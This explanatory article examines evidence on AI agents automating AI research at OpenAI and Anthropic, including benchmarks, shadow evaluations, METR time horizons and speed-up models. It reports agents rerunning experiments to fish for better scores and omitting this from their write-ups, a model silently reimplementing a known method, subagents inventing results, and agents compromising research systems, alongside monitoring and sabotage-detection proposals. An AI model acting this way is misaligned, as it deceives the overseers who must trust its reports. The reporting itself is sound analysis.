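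In OpenAI's best-known demonstration, an agent did a real job rather than compete in a contest. The company announced in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had post-trained Luna, a smaller model in the same family, and had saved the company's researchers several weeks. In post-training, developers teach a model that has learned to predict text to follow instructions and do tasks. The Decoder reported that a researcher gave Sol a "fairly under-specified prompt" telling it to find the right training configurations, pick graphics processors, launch the training script and verify that everything was working.

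Those instructions mostly describe the run phase. They refer to a script and to configurations that Sol had to find, which suggests that people had already designed most of the method. No second team did the same job for comparison, so this was a demonstration rather than an experiment. Kirgis and colleagues say Sol "helped" with the post-training, and they note that OpenAI's 81-page system card for GPT-5.6, which documents the model's abilities and risks, does not mention this.

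Anthropic gave its agents more freedom, on a problem from alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. In weak-to-strong supervision, a weaker model provides the training answers for a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. The weaker model makes mistakes, and the goal is a strong model that does well anyway. The score is the share of the performance gap recovered:

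(strong model taught by the weak one − weak model) / (strong model taught with correct answers − weak model)

Anthropic's agents, which worked in parallel and cost about $18,000, recovered 97% of the gap between a weak model's score and the score a strong model would reach if it learned from correct answers. Two human researchers recovered 23%. If the two models' scores were 60 and 80, the agents' result would be equivalent to a score of 79.4 and the researchers' to 64.6.

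This is the most impressive result on a research problem with a score. The agents had to find the methods themselves, and the difference from the human result is too large to be noise. But people chose the question and the measure, and two researchers working for a limited time are a weak baseline. The methods also did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so part of the 97% may come from peculiarities of the small models and datasets on which the agents could check their progress.

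### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval is a scored test of whether agents can come up with something as good as a recent human invention without having seen it. In the test described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), the invention was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training technique in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 GPU-hours, worth thousands of dollars, and a strong existing method to improve on, but no internet access. Each agent had to think of an idea, implement it, analyse the results and decide when to stop.

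Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. But it made training much slower, and when Epoch AI compared scores after similar training times, the part that counted achieved only 15%. Even that seems to have come from copying methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both agents made their results look better than they were. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a higher score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (a checkpoint is a saved copy of the model during training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups described their mechanisms at length without making clear that those mechanisms did little or were not new. Owen and Bye can't say how much of this was intentional.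 Intent hardly matters to a laboratory, because an expert has to recheck everything either way, which takes some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

A follow-up suggests that the agents lacked more than the idea. Two newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training and showed signs of remembering it. GPT-6 Astra got the best score of any agent by partly reimplementing SDPO, without saying so, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 also failed to match the published score, even though Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper. So these agents still have difficulty turning a known idea into a working method, at least when the idea is subtle and the training runs are noisy.

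The main weakness of the test is its choice of target. SDPO was picked in hindsight as a success among many human attempts, most of which nobody hears about. A good human researcher given 3,000 GPU-hours and told to invent something equally useful might well fail too, and nobody has measured how often. One invention is also a small sample. Fable 5 may have been at a disadvantage, since Kirgis and colleagues say Anthropic deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. It still came first in Prime Intellect's speedrun, however.

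### Questions from unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues removed the score altogether. Submitting open-ended research to a conference is an obvious way to judge it, but peer review is a noisy test. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. AI-written papers have passed peer review. One of three by a system called the AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a 2025 workshop. But a developer can submit many papers and announce only the ones that succeed.

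Kirgis and colleagues developed an alternative called the shadow evaluation. They give an agent the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, then ask the paper's authors to grade the agent's work. The agent can't have memorised the answer and can't look it up, and the graders have spent months on the question.

They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about the question on personality traits. The other was about a type of model that makes predictions from tables of data, such as medical records, and can fail without warning when new data differ from the examples it was given. The task was to use a property specific to this type of model to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy drops, but not in response to harmless changes.

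The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness that works with models from different companies. For each question it had $3,000 to spend on model use, separate credits for graphics processors, full internet access and five days, which the team extended to six. It could start subagents, check its remaining budgets at any time and have several AI tools review its drafts. The human authors helped set the budgets but gave no hints about promising approaches.

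Graders rejected both papers, giving the personality paper a 2 ("Reject") and the alarm paper a 1 ("Strong Reject") on a scale from 1 to 6. David Africa, who graded the personality paper, called its experiments and methodological choices "bizarre, and hard to understand". In the alarm paper, the agent tried a handful of signals from inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

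The agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. The only technical obstacle they couldn't overcome was a bug in OpenClaw, although 9 of 11 collaborators had predicted before the results came in that the agent would get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve. Both graders also found the agents' opening hypotheses similar to their own early ideas. The failures came later, and Kirgis and colleagues sort them into five modes.

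1. Poor judgement of what good research requires. The agents tested reasonable hypotheses on small, synthetic or hand-picked data and then treated the negative results as findings. Their own reviews were too kind as well, mostly giving a "Weak Reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright.

2. Little creativity when a design failed. The AI reviews raised many of the experts' objections, and in some fifteen rounds of revision the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Africa wrote that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

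3. No real backtracking. In the alarm project, the agent considered six approaches and ruled them all out within 14 hours. It had about 110 hours left before the original deadline and never tried a different kind of solution.

4. A weak grasp of time and money. Both runs ended with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five.

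5. Drifting away from instructions. The agents acknowledged rules about exploration time and paper length early on and later ignored them. Both papers ran over the nine-page limit, which at NeurIPS means rejection without review.

Unlike Epoch AI, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. The agents began with exciting claims but withdrew them when the evidence didn't support them, and the main agent caught all five cases in which a subagent had invented or misreported results. The choice of model doesn't fully explain the difference, because GPT-5.6 Sol hid its reruns from Epoch AI but honestly reported a negative finding when the team repeated the alarm project with it. A likely explanation is that Epoch AI's task had a number that reruns could raise, whereas a paper for expert readers had no such number. This is still a guess, because there were so few runs of each kind.

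The repeat with Sol was mainly a check on the harness. It used Codex, OpenAI's own harness for its models, and reproduced most of the failures, including experiments too small to settle anything. Sol did work with real-world data, which the earlier agents had barely used, but it managed its budget badly, spending the $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more resources would have changed the result, because the first agents left theirs unused, but Sol ran out of money when it had only just begun to scale up a candidate solution.

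Between the pilot and the main runs, the team also asked Fable 5 to improve the harness using the pilots' logs. The model made sweeping changes based on single examples, and none of them fixed the underlying problems. AIDE² improved its harness through similar editing, but it could measure every rewrite against private scores.

### How far the shadow evaluations can be trusted

Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their study, which rests on two questions and five runs, two of them pilots. The graders, who also co-authored the study, knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The agents had to produce a paper and could not just report that they had failed, which may have led them to present negative results as findings. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest models.

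Two members of the core team acknowledge in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) that their views on RSI could have influenced the work. The team recruited collaborators who disagreed with them and published the reviews, along with the logs for the paper that is now public. Some collaborators attributed the failures to faulty reasoning, or to getting locked into an early belief, rather than to a lack of creativity. I would give little weight to which label is used, since the description of what the agents did is the same in each case.

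A more serious limitation is that the models date from the middle of 2026. Kirgis and colleagues supported their reading with an Epoch AI finding that models did not improve at a complex board game after 30 attempts. Epoch AI has since reported that frontier models from GPT-6 Astra onwards score above the median human at that game. The newest models still fall short on office work, however. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, including planning research projects, and the best two averaged 65%. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither of those newer models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Nobody has yet published a shadow evaluation of either of them.

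A deeper disagreement is whether open-ended research matters for RSI. If a company can build much better models by raising one well-defined score after another, agents could greatly speed up progress even if they write bad papers. Kapoor and Narayanan expect this approach to work for narrow goals such as efficiency but not to produce broad self-improvement. Their study can't settle the question, and Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended work.

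### Time horizons and why they are getting harder to measure

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. It records or estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, gives the tasks to a model and fits a curve to the successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × (log h − log t)))

Here *t* is the human time for a task, *b* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%. According to METR (2026), a twelve-hour horizon means that a model has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a human twelve hours. It does not mean that the model can work alone for twelve hours, and the model usually finishes much sooner.

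The length of the tasks AI models can complete, measured by how long they take a person, has grown very quickly. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) puts this time horizon at about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022, 40 minutes for o1 in 2024 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. METR published new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to figures from The Information, cited in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons double roughly every 3.6 months.

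METR says in the full title of its update that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, and the best models were passing nearly all of the older set. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. She adds that the set had few very long tasks and that the human completion times for those were often guesses. The November update added longer tasks, but their human completion times are also estimates.

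The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR revised its task set in January 2026, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, although the models had not changed. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR found that the measurement depended heavily on how it detected and treated some of the model's behaviour during the tests, so a single number would have been misleading.

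Even a precise horizon would apply only to tasks like METR's, which are mostly self-contained and easy to check. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that, at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed on its own research work. The extrapolation Naam criticizes is not a METR measurement, but a shorter horizon on research work fits the shadow evaluations.

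### What agents do well in each phase

Agents are strongest in the *run* phase. They can operate a cluster for days, recover from crashes and keep hundreds of experiments going with little help. They are nearly as good at *building* when the specification is clear and a test shows whether the code works. They are less reliable when code can run perfectly and still implement the method badly. Fable 5, for example, had trouble with SDPO even though it had the paper.

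When *designing* research, agents propose sensible hypotheses, often the same ones as experts, but they are poor at devising experiments that test them fairly. The speedrun showed that the best models do this much better when each experiment returns a number. *Analysis* also goes better with a fixed measure. Fable 5 and Opus 5 could separate a small gain from noise when they had one, while Opus 4.8 drew general conclusions from a few weak tests in the shadow evaluations.

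The agents' *communication* is worse than their fluency suggests. The shadow evaluation team had to ask for a rewrite because the first drafts were inscrutable, and graders still found the final versions hard to follow. The personality paper had no figures in its main text, while the human-written version had 15. Epoch AI's agents wrote more persuasively, but this was worse because their reports concealed how little had worked.

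There is least evidence on whether agents can *decide* what to study, because people chose the question in all of these experiments. METR's November update comes closest to testing this. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, which requires judging what is worth measuring. METR's researchers scored the proposals and considered none of them useful.

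## What the large AI companies report about AI in their own research

The experts who graded the shadow evaluations could read everything the agents had written. Outsiders can't read everything agents write inside OpenAI or Anthropic, so they depend on what those companies choose to count and publish.

The companies publish three kinds of figures: inputs, such as how long agents run and what their use would cost a customer; activity, such as lines of code and numbers of experiments; and success, meaning that an agent finished a task a researcher wanted done. A high figure of one kind doesn't imply a high figure of another. A company could double its spending on agents and merge three times as much code without finishing any more research. In its November report, OpenAI used similar headings but listed lines of code and experiments under "outputs", which seems generous because a team can produce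 plenty of both without learning anything.

### Running time and spending

By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of AI a day, at the prices the company charges outside developers. The Rundown AI reports that the median was $2,400 by October. That would come to $600,000 over 250 working days. The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen.

OpenAI runs its own models, so its real costs are presumably well below these list prices. The total also rises when researchers switch to a more expensive model for the same work, so the increase from $600 to $2,400 doesn't necessarily mean that agents did four times as much. And researchers who don't pay the bill have little reason to stop when the work is no longer worth the price.

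OpenAI also measures its agents' running time in workdays of eight hours each. In mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total had been lower than the humans'. In October the average was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day. An agent that spends eight hours repeating a failed approach still adds a full workday to the total, so this figure is not equivalent to five or six extra colleagues per researcher. Use also varied widely between people. In August, the top tenth of users each spent more than $7,000 a day, over eleven times the median.

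The largest reported increases come from counting text. In a post on how agents are changing work, OpenAI reported that median use in its research department was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a paper by Johnston, Holtz and other OpenAI staff and contractors, gives a similar figure for the number of tokens (small pieces of text) that models wrote for the median researcher. But use also rose 32-fold in customer support and 13-fold in the legal department, where the amount of legal work done surely did not rise 13-fold. People across the company were switching from chatbots to agents, which write far more text per request because they issue commands, check the results and try again. Some of the increase among researchers must come from the same switch.

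### Code and experiments

Anthropic's best-known figures are for the share of its code that Claude writes. In its June essay, *When AI builds itself*, the company said that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase as of May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's leaders have publicly said the share is 90% or more. According to a footnote in the essay, their estimate includes scripts and experimental code, while the 80% covers only lines merged to production.

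The typical engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. (The essay's opening gives the comparison period as 2021 to 2025, which is not quite the same, because output per engineer was flat until 2024 and started to climb in 2025.) If nearly a fifth of that code is not Claude's, then the code not credited to Claude has also grown, to perhaps one and a half times the 2024 level. It seems unlikely that engineers with a capable coding agent type more than they used to. A better explanation, given in the footnote, is that Anthropic's method of attributing code has gaps and the remainder includes automatically generated files. Claude's real share is therefore probably higher than 80%.

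These figures don't show how much more the engineers achieve. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. The company says it doesn't reward staff for lines of code, so they have less reason to pad them. But a model may still write a longer program than a person would, and people take on jobs they would otherwise have skipped when code is easy to produce. In April 2026, for example, Claude shipped over 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic presents them as work that would not have been done otherwise, so the four years shouldn't be counted as time saved.

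Code quality is harder to measure. Many Anthropic staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now about equal, though not all agree. Claude also reviews every proposed code change before it can be merged. When Anthropic tested this reviewer on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs that engineers had missed and that later caused incidents on claude.ai.

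OpenAI reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter in August 2026 was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. The company notes that its compute also grew a lot over that period, which would allow more experiments with or without agents. The number of experiments is also a poor guide to their value. Kirgis and colleagues' agents ran hundreds of experiments for papers that the graders rejected.

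Totals can also mislead by hiding a shift in which models receive computing, as happened at OpenAI in August. After early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI restricted work on it to more secure systems. The following week, the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the training work that OpenAI analysed. Researchers used the freed capacity for other models, which offset about 85% of the drop, so total computing hardly changed.

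The decline in researchers asking colleagues for technical help may be more convincing than OpenAI's more prominent measures. Several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers with experiments that wouldn't run. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts to a main technical support channel also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. Nobody has much reason to inflate these figures, and they suggest that agents now answer questions people used to answer. But this is a small part of research, and a researcher who asks an agent instead of a colleague may sometimes get a worse answer.

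### What staff think the agents are worth

Counting code can't show what would have happened without AI, so both companies also asked their staff. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams about uplift, which is how many times more a person produces with AI than with no AI models at all. The median estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was about four.

The question usefully excluded extra jobs like the 800 fixes by asking about the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway. But respondents had to imagine months of work without AI, and nobody could check their answers. In a footnote, Anthropic says that many respondents may not have thought carefully about biases or what the question meant, and cites METR's finding that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. The company expects the true figure was "somewhat lower" than four but finds a gain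 of several times plausible for much of its technical staff.

*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, challenges Anthropic's figures. Redwood cites Anthropic's statement that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it observes, or about fortyfold if the observed uplift is fourfold. Redwood guesses that speeding up staff about fivefold would be enough. If so, either the fourfold estimate is too high or Anthropic was already much closer to doubling its progress than it says.

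OpenAI asked about uplift less directly, by asking 101 people how much of their team's headcount they would give up for three months of access to frontier agents. The median answer was 40%, according to The Rundown AI. If a team of ten would give up at most four people, then six people with the agents produce about as much as ten without them, an uplift of about 1.7. A fourfold uplift would justify giving up seven or eight of the ten.

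This conversion is rough because it assumes that output is proportional to headcount, and respondents may have compared frontier agents with older agents instead of with none. Managers may also be reluctant to lose colleagues for reasons unrelated to output. Still, asking people what they would sacrifice produces a much lower number than asking how productive they feel, even though OpenAI's survey came months later and concerned newer models.

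Researchers interviewed for OpenAI's November report gave mixed accounts, which makes them more believable. They complained about "AI slop" and the agents' research judgement. They said people had come up with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that their own advantage in ideas would last.

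### How often agents succeed

Success rates come closest to measuring useful work, but each of these figures uses a different definition:

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: most open-ended coding sessions | 26% (six months earlier) | 76% (May 2026) | A Claude judge finds that the agent clearly succeeded without corrections |
| OpenAI: tasks of 2 to 4 human hours | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) | The agent finishes without anyone stepping in |
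| OpenAI: tasks of 4 to 8 human hours | 13% (March 2026) | 35% (October 2026) | The agent finishes without anyone stepping in |
| Anthropic: share of research and development that Claude "led" | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) | Claude does most of a task from a broad request while a person supervises |

Anthropic's 76% and OpenAI's 46% are not comparable, because Anthropic sorts tasks by how open-ended they are and OpenAI by how long they would take a person. An open-ended problem can still be quick to solve. Anthropic's measure also depends on the user noticing mistakes. If an engineer trusts Claude more and checks less, corrections fall and the success rate may rise even if the work is no better. The judge reads the session too and might catch some mistakes the engineer misses, but it is also a Claude model.

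OpenAI's figures depend on which tasks researchers delegate, since its agents had a 79% success rate at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing inference code. With the same agents, the overall success rate would be 52% if the delegated tasks were split evenly between the two, and about 66% if three-quarters were monitoring. The mix may have shifted in this direction, because in September OpenAI listed monitoring among the uses that had grown notably since January. The shift would have to be very large to explain a doubling by itself, so the agents probably improved as well.

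OpenAI counted success more loosely in its September report than in its November one. The September count included tasks in which a person had intervened, which made up more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months. Interventions counted the same whether they were a quick answer to a question or a complete change of plan. OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide which tasks had succeeded and left out those with an uncertain outcome. If 30 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 30 clearly fail and 40 are uncertain, the reported rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 70%.

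Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads 26% of its AI research and development avoids the problem of delegation by trying to cover all of that work. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the finest level. Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the result on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. More than 90% of the work was rated at the level of collaboration or higher, and none was rated fully autonomous.

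In a typical case of Claude "leading", it diagnoses a broken data pipeline, repairs it, tests the repair and asks an engineer whether to deploy it. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months may have been so fast partly because only tasks at level 4 or above are counted. If much of the work was just below level 4 in February, a moderate improvement would have raised a lot of it to level 4 at once. The sample may also favour AI because it comes from written records, and a conversation in which two senior researchers drop a project leaves less of a record than the code for an experiment.

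### Why the 129 research detours are not a fair contest

Anthropic also tried to measure research judgement, which none of these success rates measures separately. It looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers used Claude to work on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. In each of 129 sessions, it found a moment when the researcher went off in an unhelpful direction before getting back on track. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better next step. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time. In April, Mythos Preview won 64% of the time.

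This result doesn't show that Claude now has better research judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic chose these moments for the researcher's poor choices. Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison isn't like for like. If two equally good researchers each choose well 80% of the time, the second will do better at most of the moments when the first chose badly, and vice versa. Equal judgement would therefore produce a score well above 50% on moments like these. That score is probably below 80%, because hard moments are hard for everyone, but nobody knows what it is.

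The judge also had the result of only one option, the researcher's step, which had led nowhere. Nobody had tried the model's step, so the judge had to predict how it would have turned out.

A footnote contains the most useful number in the study. Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step had been strong, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Anthropic did this to check for bias in the judge, and it is reassuring that the judge didn't simply prefer Claude. The result also allows a rough estimate of how the model would do overall. If *p* is the share of moments that are detours, then:

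overall win rate = p × 64% + (1 − p) × 20%

If one moment in ten is a detour, the model wins about 24% of the time. It would win half the time only if detours made up 68% of all moments, and researchers who went wrong that often would get little done. The estimate leaves out ordinary moments that were neither strong nor weak, and the 20% is for the models in general, so Mythos Preview might do better. But the estimate suggests that in early 2026 the researchers' judgement was still considerably better than Claude's.

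The test is much better for comparing models with each other, because they all faced the same moments. With 129 moments, each score has a standard error of about four points, so the 13-point rise is probably real. But the test covers only one next step at a time, so it doesn't measure whether a model knows when to abandon a whole approach, a skill Claude Opus 4.8 lacked in the shadow evaluations.

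### The research intern and the 2028 goal

In autumn 2025, OpenAI announced that it would have an "automated research intern" by September 2026. In its September report, it said that it had succeeded "according to our measurements". OpenAI defined the goal and assessed the result itself, and Fortune (2026) also pointed out that the company was relying on its own metrics.

OpenAI's claim is plausible under its own definition of an intern, but that definition is easy to meet, so meeting it is little evidence of reliability. The definition sets no minimum success rate, and the phrase "under human direction" allows a person to step in as often as necessary. In October, agents finished 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided. A human intern with that record could be promising or a burden, depending on how long it took to check the rest of their work.

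OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which it describes as a system that works under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment. This is more ambitious than the previous goal, because people still set OpenAI's research priorities and its agents write very little planning text. As with the previous goal, OpenAI's report gives no success rate or set of tasks that would show whether the company had met it. An outside group could judge the claim much more easily in 2028 if OpenAI published the tasks, the pass mark and the permitted amount of human help beforehand.

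Anthropic's June essay describes possible futures without setting a date. In the one Anthropic considers most likely, AI does most of the development work while people continue to choose directions and judge results.

### What the companies gain from impressive figures

Both companies sell the agents whose usefulness they are measuring. OpenAI soon reused its figure of 3.1 agent-workdays in a commercial post explaining how better models lead customers to spend more. Anthropic, then valued at almost $1 trillion, was preparing to go public when it published its essay (Fortune, 2026). Investors have reason to care whether a company's models are speeding up its research.

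The companies have policy interests as well as commercial ones. Anthropic used the essay to argue that the world should be able to slow or pause frontier development, and OpenAI's chief scientist called for a slowdown at the time of the September report. Evidence of rapid progress supports both those arguments and the sales pitch. Neither purpose gives the companies much reason to look for evidence that agents help less than people think, though it would be too cynical to treat the warnings as advertising.

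Much of the best criticism of these figures, however, comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic published the 20% result, which weakens its own headline claim. OpenAI warned that overall progress probably won't grow as fast as its measures of agent use, and disclosed in its September report that agents had compromised its research systems. But the caveats can appear far from the figures they qualify, and people who repeat the figures often omit them. Anthropic presents the eightfold increase in code near the top of its essay, says only much later that it overstates productivity, and gives the 20% result in the last footnote.

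Outside checks have begun, but the companies still control what the public sees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative because it said the information could help other AI developers. That is a legitimate worry for a company in a close race, but the redactions leave readers to take part of METR's reasoning on trust.

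### Measures that companies could share

Comparing more companies would require common measures. Google reports that AI generates 50% of its new code, but this covers the whole company, and most of Google's code has nothing to do with AI research. Google DeepMind's results with AlphaEvolve are more relevant, but they describe particular successes rather than the share of research that AI does. OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures don't show how far Meta or the Chinese developers have automated their own work.

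*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen measures for companies, governments and outside groups to track. Several would address the weaknesses described above. A company could run randomised trials that compare people working alone, AI working alone and the two together, instead of asking staff to guess their uplift. It could also replace counts of lines of code with the proportion of AI-written code and analysis found to have defects, and report how closely people had checked it. Software that tracks how researchers spend their day would show whether they had moved from writing code to choosing experiments.

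Some of the simplest proposals track how much authority AI has. A company could keep an up-to-date list of what its agents may do without human approval, such as starting a large training run, and ask staff after every major decision how much AI contributed. These measures would be more informative about the *decide* phase than a count of planning text. Other proposals use ordinary business records, such as the number of researchers and the share of research spending that goes on compute. A rising compute share could mean that agents are replacing people, or just as easily that chips have become more expensive. This is one reason Chan and colleagues recommend interpreting the measures together.

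Chan and colleagues also expect companies to publish selectively. A strong benchmark result helps with marketing and recruitment, so a company will usually publish it, but may never publish a weak one. A finding that people with AI do far better than AI alone could undermine claims about autonomous agents. For the more sensitive measures, they suggest that companies report confidentially to governments, perhaps with only industry-wide totals made public.

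Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it allocates compute. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk teams. OpenAI has gone further in principle, saying that the law should require companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement.

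Anthropic's first oversight figures show why such measures need to be used together. According to IT之家, an automatic monitor checked more than a billion agent decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000. A separate system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for closer review, and a person reviews only the 50 or so with the highest priority. A low blocking rate could mean that the agents rarely attempt dangerous actions or that the monitor misses most of them. Chan and colleagues propose a test that would help distinguish between these explanations, in which a company instructs an AI system to sabotage research in a sealed environment and reports how often its monitors catch it.

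## How to convert faster tasks into faster research

Suppose a researcher spends half of a 40-hour week writing code, and an agent makes that half go eight times faster. The 20 hours of coding shrink to two and a half. The other 20 hours, which go on meetings, reading, planning experiments and interpreting results, stay as they were. The week's work now takes 22.5 hours, so the researcher works about 1.8 times as fast, not eight. In general:

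overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here *p* is the share of working time that AI affects and *s* is the speed-up of that share. Computer engineers call this formula Amdahl's law. With *p* = 0.5 and *s* = 8, the work as a whole goes 1.8 times as fast. Raising *s* to 80 only brings that to just under 2, and it can never exceed 2, because the other half of the work takes as long as before. Raising *p* to 0.8 while keeping *s* at 8 brings it to 3.3. An agent that helps with more kinds of work can therefore be more useful than one that does the same work faster.

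Neither number is easy to measure. The speed-up has to account for the time a person spends writing prompts, waiting, and checking and fixing the output. Time horizons don't measure that time. METR points out that an agent needing half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention takes more work. Converting a horizon into a research speed-up would require detailed records of how people spend their time with the agent, such as screen recordings.

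### Old tasks, new tasks and value

The formula also assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but they do more of the tasks that AI has made faster. Suppose the researcher still works 40 hours a week and spends half of them coding, but now produces eight times as much code. Without AI, that week's work would have taken 180 hours (160 of coding and 20 of everything else), so the speed-up is 4.5 on the new mix of work, compared with 1.8 on the old one.

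A company wants to know how much more valuable the work becomes. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) places the gain in value between the speedup on old tasks and the speedup on new ones. Suppose a data dashboard would take 20 hours to build by hand and takes one with an agent. If a researcher chose not to build it before AI, it was worth less than 20 hours of other work. It is presumably worth at least one hour, since the researcher builds it now. Counting it as 20 hours saved would be a large overestimate, as with Anthropic's 800 fixes. Cunningham and Whitfill call jobs like this "Cadillac tasks".

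Even a very large speed-up can raise output only slightly if the affected work has a small weight. In a note on task substitution, METR (2026) considered an estimate that Claude cuts the time for a task by 80%, a fivefold speed-up. If the affected work has a weight of 0.11, output rises by only about 17%. METR suspects this is still too high, because the fivefold figure comes from the jobs people bring to Claude, and other jobs in the same category may gain less.

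### Compute as a second input

Making researchers faster doesn't give them more processors for their experiments. A simple way to include both is:

research output = labour^½ × compute^½

If AI quadruples effective labour and compute stays fixed, output doubles, because output scales with the square root of labour. Output would quadruple only if compute also quadrupled.

The weights of one half were chosen for simplicity, but company budgets offer some guidance on more realistic values. A company that spends sensibly will shift money between staff and compute until an extra dollar brings the same gain from either, and in this model each input's weight then equals its share of spending. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses this reasoning and cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models.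 With a labour weight of one third, four times the labour gives 1.6 times the output. Redwood Research prefers a weight of 0.55, which gives about 2.15 times the output, but also finds 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would give 1.5 and 2.6 times.

"Four times the labour" can mean that all of a company's staff work four times as fast or that it has four times as many staff. Redwood considers the company much better off in the first case. More people can run more projects at once, but they have to coordinate, and they can't do much to shorten a chain of steps that each depend on the last.

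The simple model also fixes how easily labour and compute can replace each other. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, and a more general formula:

research output = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

When σ is 1, this becomes the square-root model. When σ is below 1, the scarcer input holds everything back, and when σ is above 1, plenty of one makes up for a lack of the other. With compute fixed, output grows like this:

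| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Output with 4 times the labour | Output with 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.98 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 30 |

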